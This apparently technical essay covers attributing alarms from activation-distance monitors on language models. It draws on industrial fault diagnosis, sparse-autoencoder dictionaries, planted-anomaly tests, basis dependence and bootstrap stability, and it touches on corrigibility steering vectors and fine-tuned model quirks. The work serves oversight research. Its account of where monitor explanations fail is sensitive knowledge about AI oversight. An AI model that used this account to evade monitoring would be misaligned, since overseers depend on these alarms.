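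The error tends to grow on inputs containing something the dictionary has no feature for. Leask and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "make sure" in an SAE with 1,536 features but not in one with 768. The smaller SAE's average squared error was 2.70 on inputs where this feature was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The larger SAE's error also rose, but only half as much. They saw a similar pattern across the 657 features of the larger SAE that had no close match in the smaller one.

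"Make sure" is common in ordinary text, but a new jailbreak or a string of gibberish may be much less like the SAE's training data and therefore harder to reconstruct. The error may then contain usable information. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work that found that much of the reconstruction error, unlike random noise, can be linearly predicted from the activations.

An unfamiliar anomaly can also activate familiar features by accident. Suppose it moves the activations by 4 along a direction that the dictionary doesn't contain, at 60 degrees to the direction of a feature for cooking recipes. In the simplified data from the two-dictionary example, the score is 16. If the SAE uses the recipe feature to rebuild as much of the movement as it can, the feature has an activation of 2 and accounts for 4 of the score. The error accounts for the other 12. A report that lists only features would put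 "cooking recipes" first.

The error should therefore appear in the ranking alongside the features. When it ranks first, the engineer can learn from the report that the dictionary doesn't describe most of what was unusual. The engineer can then look at the flagged text or find past inputs whose errors point in a similar direction. Rescaling the features' shares to add up to 100% would hide how much the dictionary missed.

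### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even a consistent dictionary with no reconstruction error might divide the activations in a way that the model never uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. The first describe statistical patterns in a layer, while the second are the quantities that the model uses in its computations. The post argues that studying each layer's activations in isolation is likely to reveal only the first kind.

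One of its examples is a model with two inputs that always lie on a complicated curve in the training data. The model treats the inputs as independent and never uses the curve, but an SAE could still learn features for small pieces of the curve because it is in the data. Another example is a layer that uses ten neurons to approximate the square of a number. Later layers read only one direction, the one that gives the square, but it can't be identified from the activations alone. The same problem arises with the coloured shapes, since an SAE may learn "blue square" even if later layers read colour and shape separately.

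How much this matters depends on what the engineer wants to explain. A distance monitor measures statistical patterns, so features of the activations can correctly explain its score. If the monitor raises an alarm on an input that lies off the curve, "off the curve" is the right explanation. But the alarm doesn't show that the model detected anything or behaved differently. The post similarly warns that such features can mislead people who use them for monitoring.

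The model's own features may not fit into a single dictionary. For example, a model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. One part of the model might read the elephant direction to recall facts about elephants, while another reads the furriness direction to work out who might have an allergy. The activation vector can be written as a sum of animal directions or as a sum of attribute directions, but adding the two sums together would count everything twice. Any division of an alarm into shares that add up to 100% therefore has to leave out one of these descriptions or shrink the shares in both.

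Defenders of SAEs reply that an explanation is for people, who can understand "blue square" as easily as "blue" and "square". A label like "blue square" is enough if the engineer only wants to know what the flagged input contained, but it is less helpful for deciding which part of the model to change.

Another response is to train the dictionary on more information about the model's computations. Transcoders, for example, learn to predict a block's output from its input, and crosscoders learn features for several layers at once. The Apollo post calls such methods promising but says their current versions probably don't solve the problem. If a layer only rotates the activations, the unused curve remains, so a crosscoder could learn features for it in both layers.

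Researchers can also intervene on a feature and see whether the model's output changes as the feature's label predicts. A feature of the unused curve should fail this test. But passing it does not establish that the model normally uses the feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing activations within a chosen subspace can have the intended effect on the output even when the model does not normally use that subspace to produce it.

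## Testing an attribution against a known cause

An engineer can test an attribution method by creating an anomaly with a known cause and checking whether the method ranks that cause first. The test is needed because an attribution can have a uniqueness proof, readable labels and a stable dictionary and still identify the wrong cause. Factory engineers have run such tests for decades, because they can imitate a broken sensor by changing one number in a table of normal readings. Their tests use the same scores as activation monitors, so the results apply to networks as long as the anomaly resembles a broken sensor.

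### Contribution plots and smearing

Many factories fit principal components to normal sensor readings, then monitor the reconstruction error and the Mahalanobis distance within the top components. After an alarm, operators look at a contribution plot, which shows each sensor's part of the score as a bar, and start with the tallest bar. For the reconstruction error, a sensor's bar is the squared difference between its actual and reconstructed readings.

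Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, showed how contribution plots can mislead. They fitted a two-component model to 45 normal batches from an industrial process, using three highly correlated measurements: the temperatures of a heating jacket and a heating coil, and the supply pressure. They then simulated a batch in which the jacket temperature and the pressure jumped halfway through, while the coil temperature stayed exactly on target. The model still produced large errors for the coil temperature. It compressed the whole batch into two numbers and rebuilt every reading from them, so the disturbance also caused errors in readings that had not changed.

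This spread, called smearing, even reached readings from before the jump. Westerhuis and colleagues removed those early errors by calculating the scores as the batch progressed, but the smearing between sensors remained.

In the worst case, the plot contains no information about which sensor is faulty. *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) considers three sensors and a model that leaves out only one direction, $p$. If $x$ is the deviation from the mean, the error vector is $(p\cdot x)\,p$, so sensor $i$ gets a bar of height $p_i^2(p\cdot x)^2$. With $p=(0.8,\,0.5,\,0.33)$, the three bars make up about 64%, 25% and 11% of the score for every input, so the third sensor gets about 11% even when it has a large fault and the other two have none.

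### Reconstruction-based contributions

Alcala and Qin's alternative measures how far the score would fall if the operator could correct one variable freely. Write the score as $x^\top Mx$, where $M$ is $\Sigma^{-1}$ for the full Mahalanobis distance, and let $\xi_i$ be the axis of variable $i$. Subtracting an amount $f$ from that variable changes the score to

$$(x-f\xi_i)^\top M(x-f\xi_i)=x^\top Mx-2f\,\xi_i^\top Mx+f^2\,\xi_i^\top M\xi_i.$$

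This is lowest at $f=\xi_i^\top Mx/\xi_i^\top M\xi_i$. The fall in the score at that point is the reconstruction-based contribution,

$$\text{RBC}_i=\frac{(\xi_i^\top Mx)^2}{\xi_i^\top M\xi_i}.$$

If only one variable has deviated from its mean, no other variable can have a larger contribution. To prove this, let $x=f\xi_j$ and write $m_{ij}$ for the entries of $M$. Then

$$\text{RBC}_j=m_{jj}f^2,\qquad \text{RBC}_i=\frac{m_{ij}^2}{m_{ii}}f^2.$$

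The score is never negative, so every two-by-two block of $M$ has a nonnegative determinant, which means $m_{ii}m_{jj}\ge m_{ij}^2$. Dividing by $m_{ii}$ and multiplying by $f^2$ gives $\text{RBC}_j\ge\text{RBC}_i$.

The guarantee allows ties. *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho, 2017) proves that all variables tie when the score is a Mahalanobis distance within a single principal component. Correcting any one variable can then bring the score to zero, so the contributions give no information about the cause.

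For the point (2, 0) in the two-dimensional example, $Mx=(5.56,\,-4.44)$ and both diagonal entries of $M$ are 2.78, so the contributions are 11.11 for $x_1$ and 7.11 for $x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to zero would remove the whole score, while raising $x_2$ to its expected value of 1.6 would leave a score of 4. The variable that moved, $x_1$, ranks first, as the proof guarantees, but $x_2$ gets 64% as much even though it did not move. With two variables, this fraction is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.99 would raise it to 98%. The contributions add up to 18.22, more than the score of 11.11, so they are not shares of it.

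The proof also assumes that everything except the fault is exactly at its mean. The point (2, 0) could instead have been a normal reading of (2, 1.6) before a fault lowered $x_2$ by 1.6, in which case the formula would rank the wrong variable first. If the normal data are Gaussian and faults of every size are equally likely in either variable, a fault in $x_1$ is about seven times as probable as one in $x_2$, so $x_1$ is still the better guess.

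Alcala and Qin measured the effect of normal variation by simulating 2,000 faults of random size, each in one of six sensors. Among the faults that the reconstruction error detected, the tallest bar in the ordinary contribution plot belonged to the faulty sensor 78.3% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the new formula. With an index that combines both scores, the figures were 95.3% and 97.9%, so changing the score helped more than changing the attribution formula.

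### What the guarantee needs from the basis

The guarantee applies only if the fault lies along one of the axes in the list. If an analyst describes the same alarm along the principal axes, the contributions equal the principal-axis shares, so the short axis ranks first with 90% of the score. But the fault was a movement along $x_1$, which lies halfway between the two principal axes, so neither axis is the correct answer.

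If a change of coordinates leaves the score unchanged, it also leaves the contribution of a given direction unchanged, by the same cancellation as in the proof for the Mahalanobis distance. For that distance, the contribution of a direction $u$ is

$$\text{RBC}_u=d^2\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and the deviation after whitening. A rotation changes the ranking only because it replaces the candidates.

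Alcala and Qin point out that $\xi$ can be any fault direction, not just the axis of a sensor, which makes the formula useful for networks. An engineer can therefore list stream coordinates, the output vectors of neurons and dictionary features together, and the proof still works for a fault along any of them. Adding a candidate does not change the contributions of the others, whereas shares that add up to the score can change whenever another direction does. If the real cause is missing from the list, however, the top entry is only the nearest candidate, and it can still account for most of the score.

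### Faults in several variables

After a rotation, a fault in one variable generally looks like simultaneous faults in many. Engineers at KU Leuven studied this harder case for ordinary sensors. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) compares three families of method, which are complete decomposition, partial decomposition and reconstruction-based contributions. For the full Mahalanobis distance on standardised data, complete decomposition gives the corr-max shares and partial decomposition gives the Shapley shares.

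All three families have smearing, because each formula contains a weighted sum of all the variables. The weights depend on how many principal components the engineer keeps, and smearing tends to be worse between correlated variables. Partial decomposition also guarantees the right answer for a single fault in otherwise average readings, but no family guarantees it for two faults.

When two variables are faulty at once, the reconstruction-based formula can rank a variable that did not move first. Suppose three variables have variance 1, and the third has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others, which have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. If the first two rise by 2 and the third stays at its mean, the score is 36.4 and the contributions are 25.3, 25.3 and 31.0. The third ranks first because it normally rises with the other two, so raising it would lower the score more than changing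 either of them alone. The Shapley shares are 18.2, 18.2 and 0, which is the right ranking here. But a variable that has moved can have a negative Shapley share, as in the earlier example of the point (3, 1.5), and then rank below variables that have not moved.

The Leuven team simulated 3,000 faulty readings for each fault size, using six sensors whose values depended on three hidden factors. For small single faults, reconstruction-based contributions worked best. For two faults, complete decomposition of the reconstruction error identified the right sensors at most 7% of the time. Ranking the sensors by how many standard deviations each was from its own mean worked better overall than any of the three families. The team therefore recommends using correlations to detect a fault, but using them to locate it only when the principal components have a clear physical meaning.

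Fuentes-García and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a broader test. They took normal readings, altered one to three variables until one of the two scores reached twice its alarm limit, and divided the average contribution of the altered variables by that of the others. A ratio of 1 means that the method doesn't distinguish the altered variables from the rest. Squaring each variable's own deviation usually gave the highest ratio. But the design of both studies favours this rule, because they create faults by altering the same variables that they count as the right answer. In a rotated basis, the rule would be just as misleading as the other methods.

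Another approach looks for a small set of variables whose correction would bring the score down. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation*, start from a method that estimates the whole fault vector $f$ by minimising

$$(x-f)^\top M(x-f)+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|.$$

The penalty sets most entries of $f$ to zero, which reduces smearing. But when variables are strongly correlated, it can select the wrong ones, so Chen and colleagues penalise whole blocks of related variables instead. Both versions require the fault to involve few variables or blocks in the chosen basis, so a rotation that mixes all the variables removes their advantage.

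### Attacks on industrial systems

Real faults also have effects that can look more unusual than the faults themselves. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) tests eight attribution methods, along with the simple baseline of ranking variables by their prediction error, on five anomaly detectors. It uses 156 manipulations of sensors and of actuators such as valves and pumps, 67 from attacks on two real water systems and 89 from a simulated chemical plant.

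The table shows how well the baseline did when each detector first raised an alarm. A relative rank of 0.2 means the manipulated variable is, on average, 20% of the way down the list, and guessing would give about 0.5. The last three detectors are neural networks.

| Detector | Ranked first | In the top ten | Average relative rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
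| Convolutional network | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

Earlier work had found the right component among the top few in eight of ten attacks. The more elaborate attribution methods did no better than the baseline at the moment of the alarm, but several clearly beat it in a test where Fung and colleagues changed one input by two standard deviations and left everything else alone. For one water system and the convolutional network, a saliency map, which uses the slope of the error with respect to each input, ranked the changed input 2.6 on average, compared with 16.4 for the baseline.

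Timing explains much of the difference. When an alarm comes early, the detector's input contains little evidence of the attack, and when it comes late, other components have already reacted. When the team instead used the stretch of data that began with the attack, the average relative rank for LEMNA, which fits a simple model around the input, improved from 0.246 to 0.112 on the convolutional network. This is hard to do in practice because an operator usually doesn't know when an attack began. LEMNA also had much more trouble attributing attacks on several components at once.

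The team asked seven people who work with such systems how accurate a list would have to be. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave a list of ten variables an average rating of 4.29 if it missed the cause 5% of the time, but 1.57 if it missed the cause 40% of the time. The convolutional network's top ten missed the cause in 32% of detected attacks, even though everyone agreed on which variables to list.

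### Planting an anomaly in a network

To run the test on a network, an engineer can add a multiple of a known direction $v$ to a normal activation vector and increase the multiple until the monitor raises an alarm. The engineer then ranks the candidates in each basis and records where the known cause appears. Adding $v$ at the layer the monitor reads gives a clean test, like the one with a single changed input. Adding it several layers earlier is more realistic because the layers in between can react to it.

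To see how much the basis can matter, suppose the normal data have 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1. The Shapley, corr-max and reconstruction-based formulas all assign each coordinate its square, so the choice among them makes no difference. Adding 20 units of $v$ raises the score by about 400, or more than four standard deviations.

If $v$ is one of the axes, that axis contributes about 400, and the largest of the others typically contributes about 14. A random rotation leaves the alarm the same, but even the coordinate closest to $v$ then moves by only about 1.2 standard deviations. The top contribution is about 15, or 0.3% of the score, and its coordinate ranks first mostly because of normal variation.

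The choice of $v$ can also determine which basis performs best. If an engineer plants anomalies along SAE directions, the SAE will probably explain them best, and the same applies to neurons. A fair comparison should therefore include several types of anomaly.

| What the engineer changes | Known cause | Basis that the test favours |
|---|---|---|
| One MLP neuron's activation | That neuron | Neurons |
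| The vector, along one SAE feature's direction | That feature | That SAE |
| The vector, along the average difference between two sets of prompts | The concept that separates the prompts | None by design |
| The model's weights, by fine-tuning in a behaviour | That behaviour | None by design |

The last two types are closer to real alarms but harder to score, because someone has to judge whether "neuron 2,760" or a feature's label matches the concept. The judge should not know which basis each answer came from. As with neuron descriptions, a random basis should serve as the baseline.

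### What researchers have tested so far

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) ran something close to a planted-direction test in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They calculated a direction for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of contrasting prompts and passed it through an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The most active features were nearly the same as for a vector of zeros. Feature 4888, for example, had an activation of 95.04 for the corrigibility direction and 89.06 for the zeros. These features came from constants in the encoder that normally offset what all activation vectors have in common. The corrigibility direction lacks that common part because it is a difference between activations, and making it longer did not solve the problem.

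The SAE also can't represent a decrease in a feature, because its feature activations are never negative. A decrease can instead activate another feature that points roughly the opposite way. Mayne and colleagues suggest passing both original activation vectors through the SAE and subtracting the results. A planted-anomaly test should likewise compare the SAE's feature activations for the normal and altered vectors.

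Other researchers plant many directions at once to test the dictionary itself. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with some features correlated and others arranged in hierarchies. They checked how well each SAE feature detected its closest known direction, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false detections. The best SAEs scored about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained on the known answers. One SAE design rebuilt the activations best but did poorly at finding the known features, so low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

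The benchmark assumes that every feature is a straight direction, which may not be true in real networks. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes the planted directions more realistic by taking them from an SAE trained on Gemma 3 270M, but it keeps only directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. This leaves out the overlaps that make attribution hard.

*MIB* (2025) compares bases inside real language models. Its tasks have known intermediate variables, such as the country a city belongs to, and each method must find the part of an activation vector that carries the variable. Changing that part should change the model's answer to match the variable's new value. A method that learned its directions from the known variables did best. Selections of SAE features or principal components generally did no better than selections of ordinary coordinates. A selection can include many coordinates,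 so this result doesn't show that single coordinates are good explanations. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports better results on the same benchmark with a method that divides the activation space into regions, each with its own local directions.

Fine-tuned models allow an attribution to be tested against a known behaviour rather than a known direction. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applies existing SAEs to versions of Gemma 3 1B with trained-in quirks and measures how many of the top features are relevant to the quirk. It ranks features both by their activation and by how much fine-tuning increased that activation. The study concludes that interpretability depends strongly on how the quirk was trained in, so a test with only one type of fine-tuning could be misleading. Neuron-based audits have also uncovered trained-in behaviours, but by comparing two models rather than explaining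 a monitor's alarm.

There appears to be no published study in which researchers plant a known cause, wait for an activation monitor to raise an alarm, and score the explanation in several bases. EleutherAI's quirky models would be a good starting point, because the names in the prompt are a known cause and the group already has monitors for the quirks. The group has not tested whether an explanation of the monitors' alarms would lead an engineer to the names.

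## Measuring how far an explanation changes with the basis

An engineer investigating a real alarm has no planted cause to compare the explanation with, but can change something that shouldn't matter, recompute the explanation, and check whether the same components still rank highest. If they don't, the original list depended on an arbitrary choice.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out which choice matters, keep the flagged activation vector and the rule for dividing the score fixed, and change one other thing at a time:

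1. Compute the shares in the model's own coordinates, with the normal mean as the baseline.
2. Change only the basis. Use the principal axes, at least two SAEs trained with different random seeds, and about 100 random rotations of the whitened coordinates.
3. Return to the original basis and change only the normal data, by resampling them and estimating their mean and covariance again.
4. Return to the original data and change only the baseline, for example to the average of harmless inputs on the same subject.

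The principal axes also come from the normal data, and axes with nearly equal variances can change considerably between resamples. Holding the axes fixed in step 3 prevents resampling from also changing the basis.

For step 4, suppose the baseline is a reference vector $r$ instead of the mean. The Shapley shares of the Mahalanobis score become

$$\phi=(x-r)\circ\Sigma^{-1}(x+r-2\mu),$$

and they add up to the difference between the two vectors' scores.

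The table applies this to the flagged point (2, 0) from the two-dimensional example, using Shapley shares throughout. It is based on 100 normal inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and the range covers about 95% of resamples. The alternative baseline is (2, 1.6), where $x_2$ has the value it usually has when $x_1=2$.

| What changes | One share | The other share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $x_1$: 100% | $x_2$: 0% |
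| Basis: principal axes | long axis: 10% | short axis: 90% |
| Normal data: resampled | $x_1$: 92% to 108% | $x_2$: −8% to 8% |
| Baseline: (2, 1.6) | $x_1$: 0% | $x_2$: 100% |

More normal data would narrow the range in the third row, but it would not reduce the other two changes, which matter far more here. The score is less stable than the shares. It ranges from roughly 8 to 15 across the resamples, so in some of them the point does not raise an alarm.

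### Measuring the agreement between two lists

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when two explanations disagree. Most looked at the top five to ten features, their order and their signs. Nearly all ignored the exact values, which they considered impossible to compare between methods.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the sets of the $k$ components with the largest absolute shares in each explanation, the overlap is

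$$\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement counts only the components that also have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings of $n$ components. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between component $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For the suspicious bank note, the corr-max and Shapley rules both rank the two margins as the top two measurements, but in opposite order, so the top-two overlap is 1 and the rank agreement is 0. The overlap for the top three is 0.67, and the rank correlation over all six measurements is 0.89.

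Two lists of $k$ components drawn at random from $n$ overlap by $k/n$ on average. In one test, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists had to have at least three in common. For the top ten of 4,096 coordinates, the average chance overlap is 0.2%. Rank correlation is less useful with so many coordinates, because it mostly compares the order of thousands of negligible shares.

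It also helps to know how concentrated the shares are. If they are non-negative fractions $s_i$ that add up to 1, the effective number of components is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

This is 1 if one component has the whole score and $n$ if all the shares are equal. The bank note's corr-max shares give 4.4 out of a possible 6. The formula fails for negative shares. For example, the point (3, 1.5) has shares of 133% and −33%, which would give 0.53 components.

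### Comparing lists with no names in common

Overlap and rank correlation can't compare "axis 12" with a feature called "password cracking". The engineer first has to turn each list back into an arrow in activation space, by multiplying each named direction by its coefficient in the deviation and adding up the results. If $a$ and $b$ are the arrows for two lists, their cosine relative to the normal data is

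$$\frac{a^\top\Sigma^{-1}b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma^{-1}b}},$$

which has the same value in all linear coordinates.

The small dictionary's explanation of the earlier alarm was "hacking", and the large dictionary's was mainly "password cracking" and "network scanning". The first explanation gives the arrow $4b$ and the second gives $3.2b+1.2u_1+1.2u_2$, where $b$ is now the hacking direction. The cosine between the two arrows is 0.88, although the two lists have no names in common.

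Two arrows may have a high cosine with each other only because both lists cover most of the deviation. Here the arrows have cosines of 0.91 and 0.99 with the deviation, and two otherwise unrelated arrows with those values would have a cosine of about 0.90 with each other. Agreement between the arrows is more informative when both lists are short and cover little of the deviation.

An engineer can also match single directions by their ordinary cosine. Searching many candidates for a match raises the cosine expected by chance, and *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) derives the distribution of the best match. With 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best match typically has a cosine of about 0.07, far below the 0.7 threshold used in several SAE studies. For groups of directions, the engineer can measure the angles between the subspaces they span.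 *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average angle of about 88.7 degrees between random subspaces of a few dimensions in a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions.

### The largest share in a random basis

In any basis, some component has to come first. To see how large its share would be by chance, whiten the deviation and rotate it at random. As in the kurtosis test, the coordinates then behave like $n$ independent standard Gaussian numbers $g_1,\dots,g_n$, rescaled. Coordinate $i$ therefore has the share

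$$s_i=\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\approx\frac{g_i^2}{n}.$$

The approximation holds because the sum is close to $n$ when $n$ is large.

Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the square of a standard Gaussian number is below $t$. The probability that every share is below $t/n$ is then about $F(t)^n$. For $n=4{,}096$ this equals one half at $t=14.1$, a value that a single coordinate exceeds only about once in 5,900 draws. The largest share is therefore typically

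$$\frac{14.1}{4{,}096}\approx 0.35\%,$$

and it exceeds 0.47% only 5% of the time. A lemma in *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (2021) puts the expected largest square at no more than $2\ln n$, so the average largest share can't exceed 0.41%. The ten largest shares together come to about 2.7%, and the effective number of components is about $n/3$, or 1,365.

These percentages do not depend on the size of the alarm. In the planted example from the previous section, one axis added 400 to a normal score of about 4,096, so its share was about 9%. That is about 25 times the chance level, so the deviation clearly lines up with that axis.

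Such a result shows alignment with an axis, but it doesn't show that the axis is meaningful. The axis could be an outlier dimension that regulates scale, or it could stand out just as much on harmless inputs. An engineer who picks the most striking of many alarms also needs a stricter standard, because the highest top share among 1,000 alarms would be about 0.67% by chance.

The largest Shapley share expected by chance, in a randomly rotated basis, is higher when the coordinates are correlated. It depends on the cosine between the deviation $z$ and $\Sigma^{-1}z$. If that cosine is 0.1, the largest share is typically about 1.8%, so a share of 1.5% would be unremarkable. The safest way to estimate the chance level is to simulate random rotations with the same rule that produced the explanation.

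*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares whole models using a similar control. It measures how well the axes of two Pythia models with different random seeds match, then subtracts the match in a randomly rotated basis. The difference is close to zero before training and grows most after about 60 billion tokens. This fits the earlier evidence that training, rather than the architecture, makes a model's axes special.

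### Resampling the normal data

Garthwaite and Koch used the bootstrap to put intervals around the bank note's shares. They drew 100 notes at random from the 100 genuine ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the mean, the covariance and the shares. They did this 100,000 times and took the middle 95% of each measurement's shares as its interval. The intervals were wide, especially for the largest shares, and extended further above the estimated shares than below them. The two margins still contributed noticeably more than the two heights, but Garthwaite and Koch thought few other conclusions were firm.

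The method needs more care with activations because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct vectors in the original data. For a stream with 4,096 coordinates, an engineer needs about 6,500 normal vectors for a typical resample to have an invertible covariance matrix.

Even with 10,000 independent Gaussian vectors, errors in the estimated covariance raise a new normal vector's squared distance by about 69% on average, and resampling nearly doubles it again. The engineer should therefore compute intervals for each part's percentage of the score rather than its raw value. The engineer should also resample whole conversations, since tokens from the same conversation are not independent.

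Researchers have found similar instability in circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that matter most for a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much each connection in GPT-2 small affected the answer to individual prompts. The effects varied across prompts by about half their average size, even when computed exactly. A common gradient approximation increased the relative variation further.

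They then searched for circuits in 100 bootstrap samples for each of three models and three tasks. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share 72% of their connections. Changing the method's settings on the same data could lower the index further, in one case to 0.086 between a circuit and the typical one.

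Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average index of 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, for calling a circuit stable. Two top-ten lists in an alarm report would have to share about nine names to reach that index. They also recommend reporting stability routinely.

Some of the variation may reflect real differences in the model's processing. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced the variation between resamples with a better search method, but they also found that prompts with different wording tend to activate different circuits. If two versions of a flagged prompt produce different explanations, the model may be processing them differently.

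### Disagreement between methods and baselines

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on the same predictions and found that how much the methods agreed depended heavily on the data. For a news classifier with words as features, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, two methods that used large patches of pixels as features had an overlap of 0.95, while two that used single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001. The methods also differed, so feature size can't explain the whole gap, but the comparison suggests that methods may agree more easily on broad groups than on single components.

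In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled such disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

A poor choice of baseline can change an explanation even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks for recognising handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same values minus 1, with a constant in the first layer to cancel the shift. The networks had the same weights and made the same predictions, but multiplying each input by its gradient and using integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both gave them different explanations.

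An all-black image worked as a baseline for integrated gradients when every image was shifted uniformly, because the baseline shifted with the data. It failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern. For a linear probe, measuring each activation from its mean passes the test for any constant shift, because the mean moves with the data.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a better baseline can't solve the whole problem. It considers methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, whose shares add up to the difference from the baseline and which treat each feature separately when the features don't interact. A feature's share also depends on how the model behaves far from the input, towards the baseline, so for any share and any behaviour near the input, a flexible enough class of models contains a model with both.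 Without further assumptions, using the share alone to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output is no better than guessing.

In their experiments with real datasets, Shapley values and integrated gradients indeed performed close to random guessing. The theorem does not apply to linear probes or Mahalanobis distances, because their formulas are too simple. It matters for monitors with nonlinear layers and for explanations of the language model's own output.

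Even with a Mahalanobis distance, a component with a share of zero can affect the score. At the point (2, 0), for example, $x_2$ has a share of zero, but raising it by 0.1 lowers the score from 11.11 to 10.25. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it directly by changing the feature and running the model many times.

### Setting a component back to normal

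The direct test for an alarm is to set the named component to its normal value and compute the score again. With whitened coordinates, the score falls by exactly the component's share. With Shapley shares in correlated coordinates, setting coordinate $k$ to its mean lowers the score by

$$2\phi_k-\omega_{kk}z_k^2.$$

At the point (2, 1), the score is 5 and $x_1$'s share of it is 6.67, but resetting $x_1$ lowers the score by only 2.22. A report should therefore give both the share and the measured drop in the score.

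Zero is often the wrong value to reset a coordinate to, because the reset can itself create an anomaly. If an outlier coordinate has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6, setting it to zero would add 100 to a diagonal Mahalanobis distance.

Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, used a detector's own idea of normal. Their autoencoders listened to an industrial wood planer and scored each recording by its reconstruction error. The researchers replaced the highlighted parts of a recording with their reconstructions and measured how far the error fell:

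$$\text{faithfulness}=\max\left(1-\frac{\text{error after}}{\text{error before}},\;0\right).$$

The best explanation at strict thresholds highlighted the places with the largest errors, which gave it an advantage because the score sums those errors. Replacing the same number of parts at random is a useful control.

A fall in the score does not show whether the model's behaviour has changed, so behaviour needs a separate test. The engineer edits the activation vector, lets the model continue, and compares several responses with and without the edit. An equally large edit in a random direction shows how much disruption to expect from any edit of that size. Strengthening the component is also worthwhile, because Anthropic found with Mythos Preview that strengthening and weakening a feature can both suppress the same behaviour.

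Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the way a feature varies with the output on natural prompts does not generally determine what happens when someone changes the feature, so observation can't replace this test. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the language spoken in Turkey. Switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

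Across four models, gradients correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases. Linear probes were correct in 17–35%, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Gradients can therefore help choose which components to test using little compute, although they became unreliable for most features when Guo and colleagues made very large changes.

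The table gives the likely meaning of each combination of results.

| Alarm score after the reset | Model's behaviour | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Changes | The monitor and the model both respond to this component |
| Falls | Stays the same | The monitor responds to something that the model doesn't need here |
| Stays high | Changes | The component matters to the model but doesn't explain the alarm |
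| Stays high | Stays the same | The component alone explains neither |

Unchanged behaviour is weak evidence, because the model may carry the same information in several places.

### Why another basis can pass the same test

Three changes stop the alarm at the point (2, 0). As in the previous section, correcting $x_1$ lowers the score to 0 and correcting $x_2$ lowers it to 4. Setting the short principal axis to its mean lowers it to 1.11. Passing this test therefore can't show which of the three was the cause.

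Tests of behaviour can also succeed in more than one basis. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives an example with three neurons. We can build such an example by setting $h_1$ and $h_3$ equal to the input, $h_2$ to 0, and the output to $2h_2+h_3$. An input of 1 gives the neurons the values (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

Copying $h_3$ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and changes the output to 5, as it should. Copying only the component along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. But $h_1$ isn't connected to the output, and $h_2$ never varies on real inputs, so this second edit works by activating a path through $h_2$ that the network doesn't normally use.

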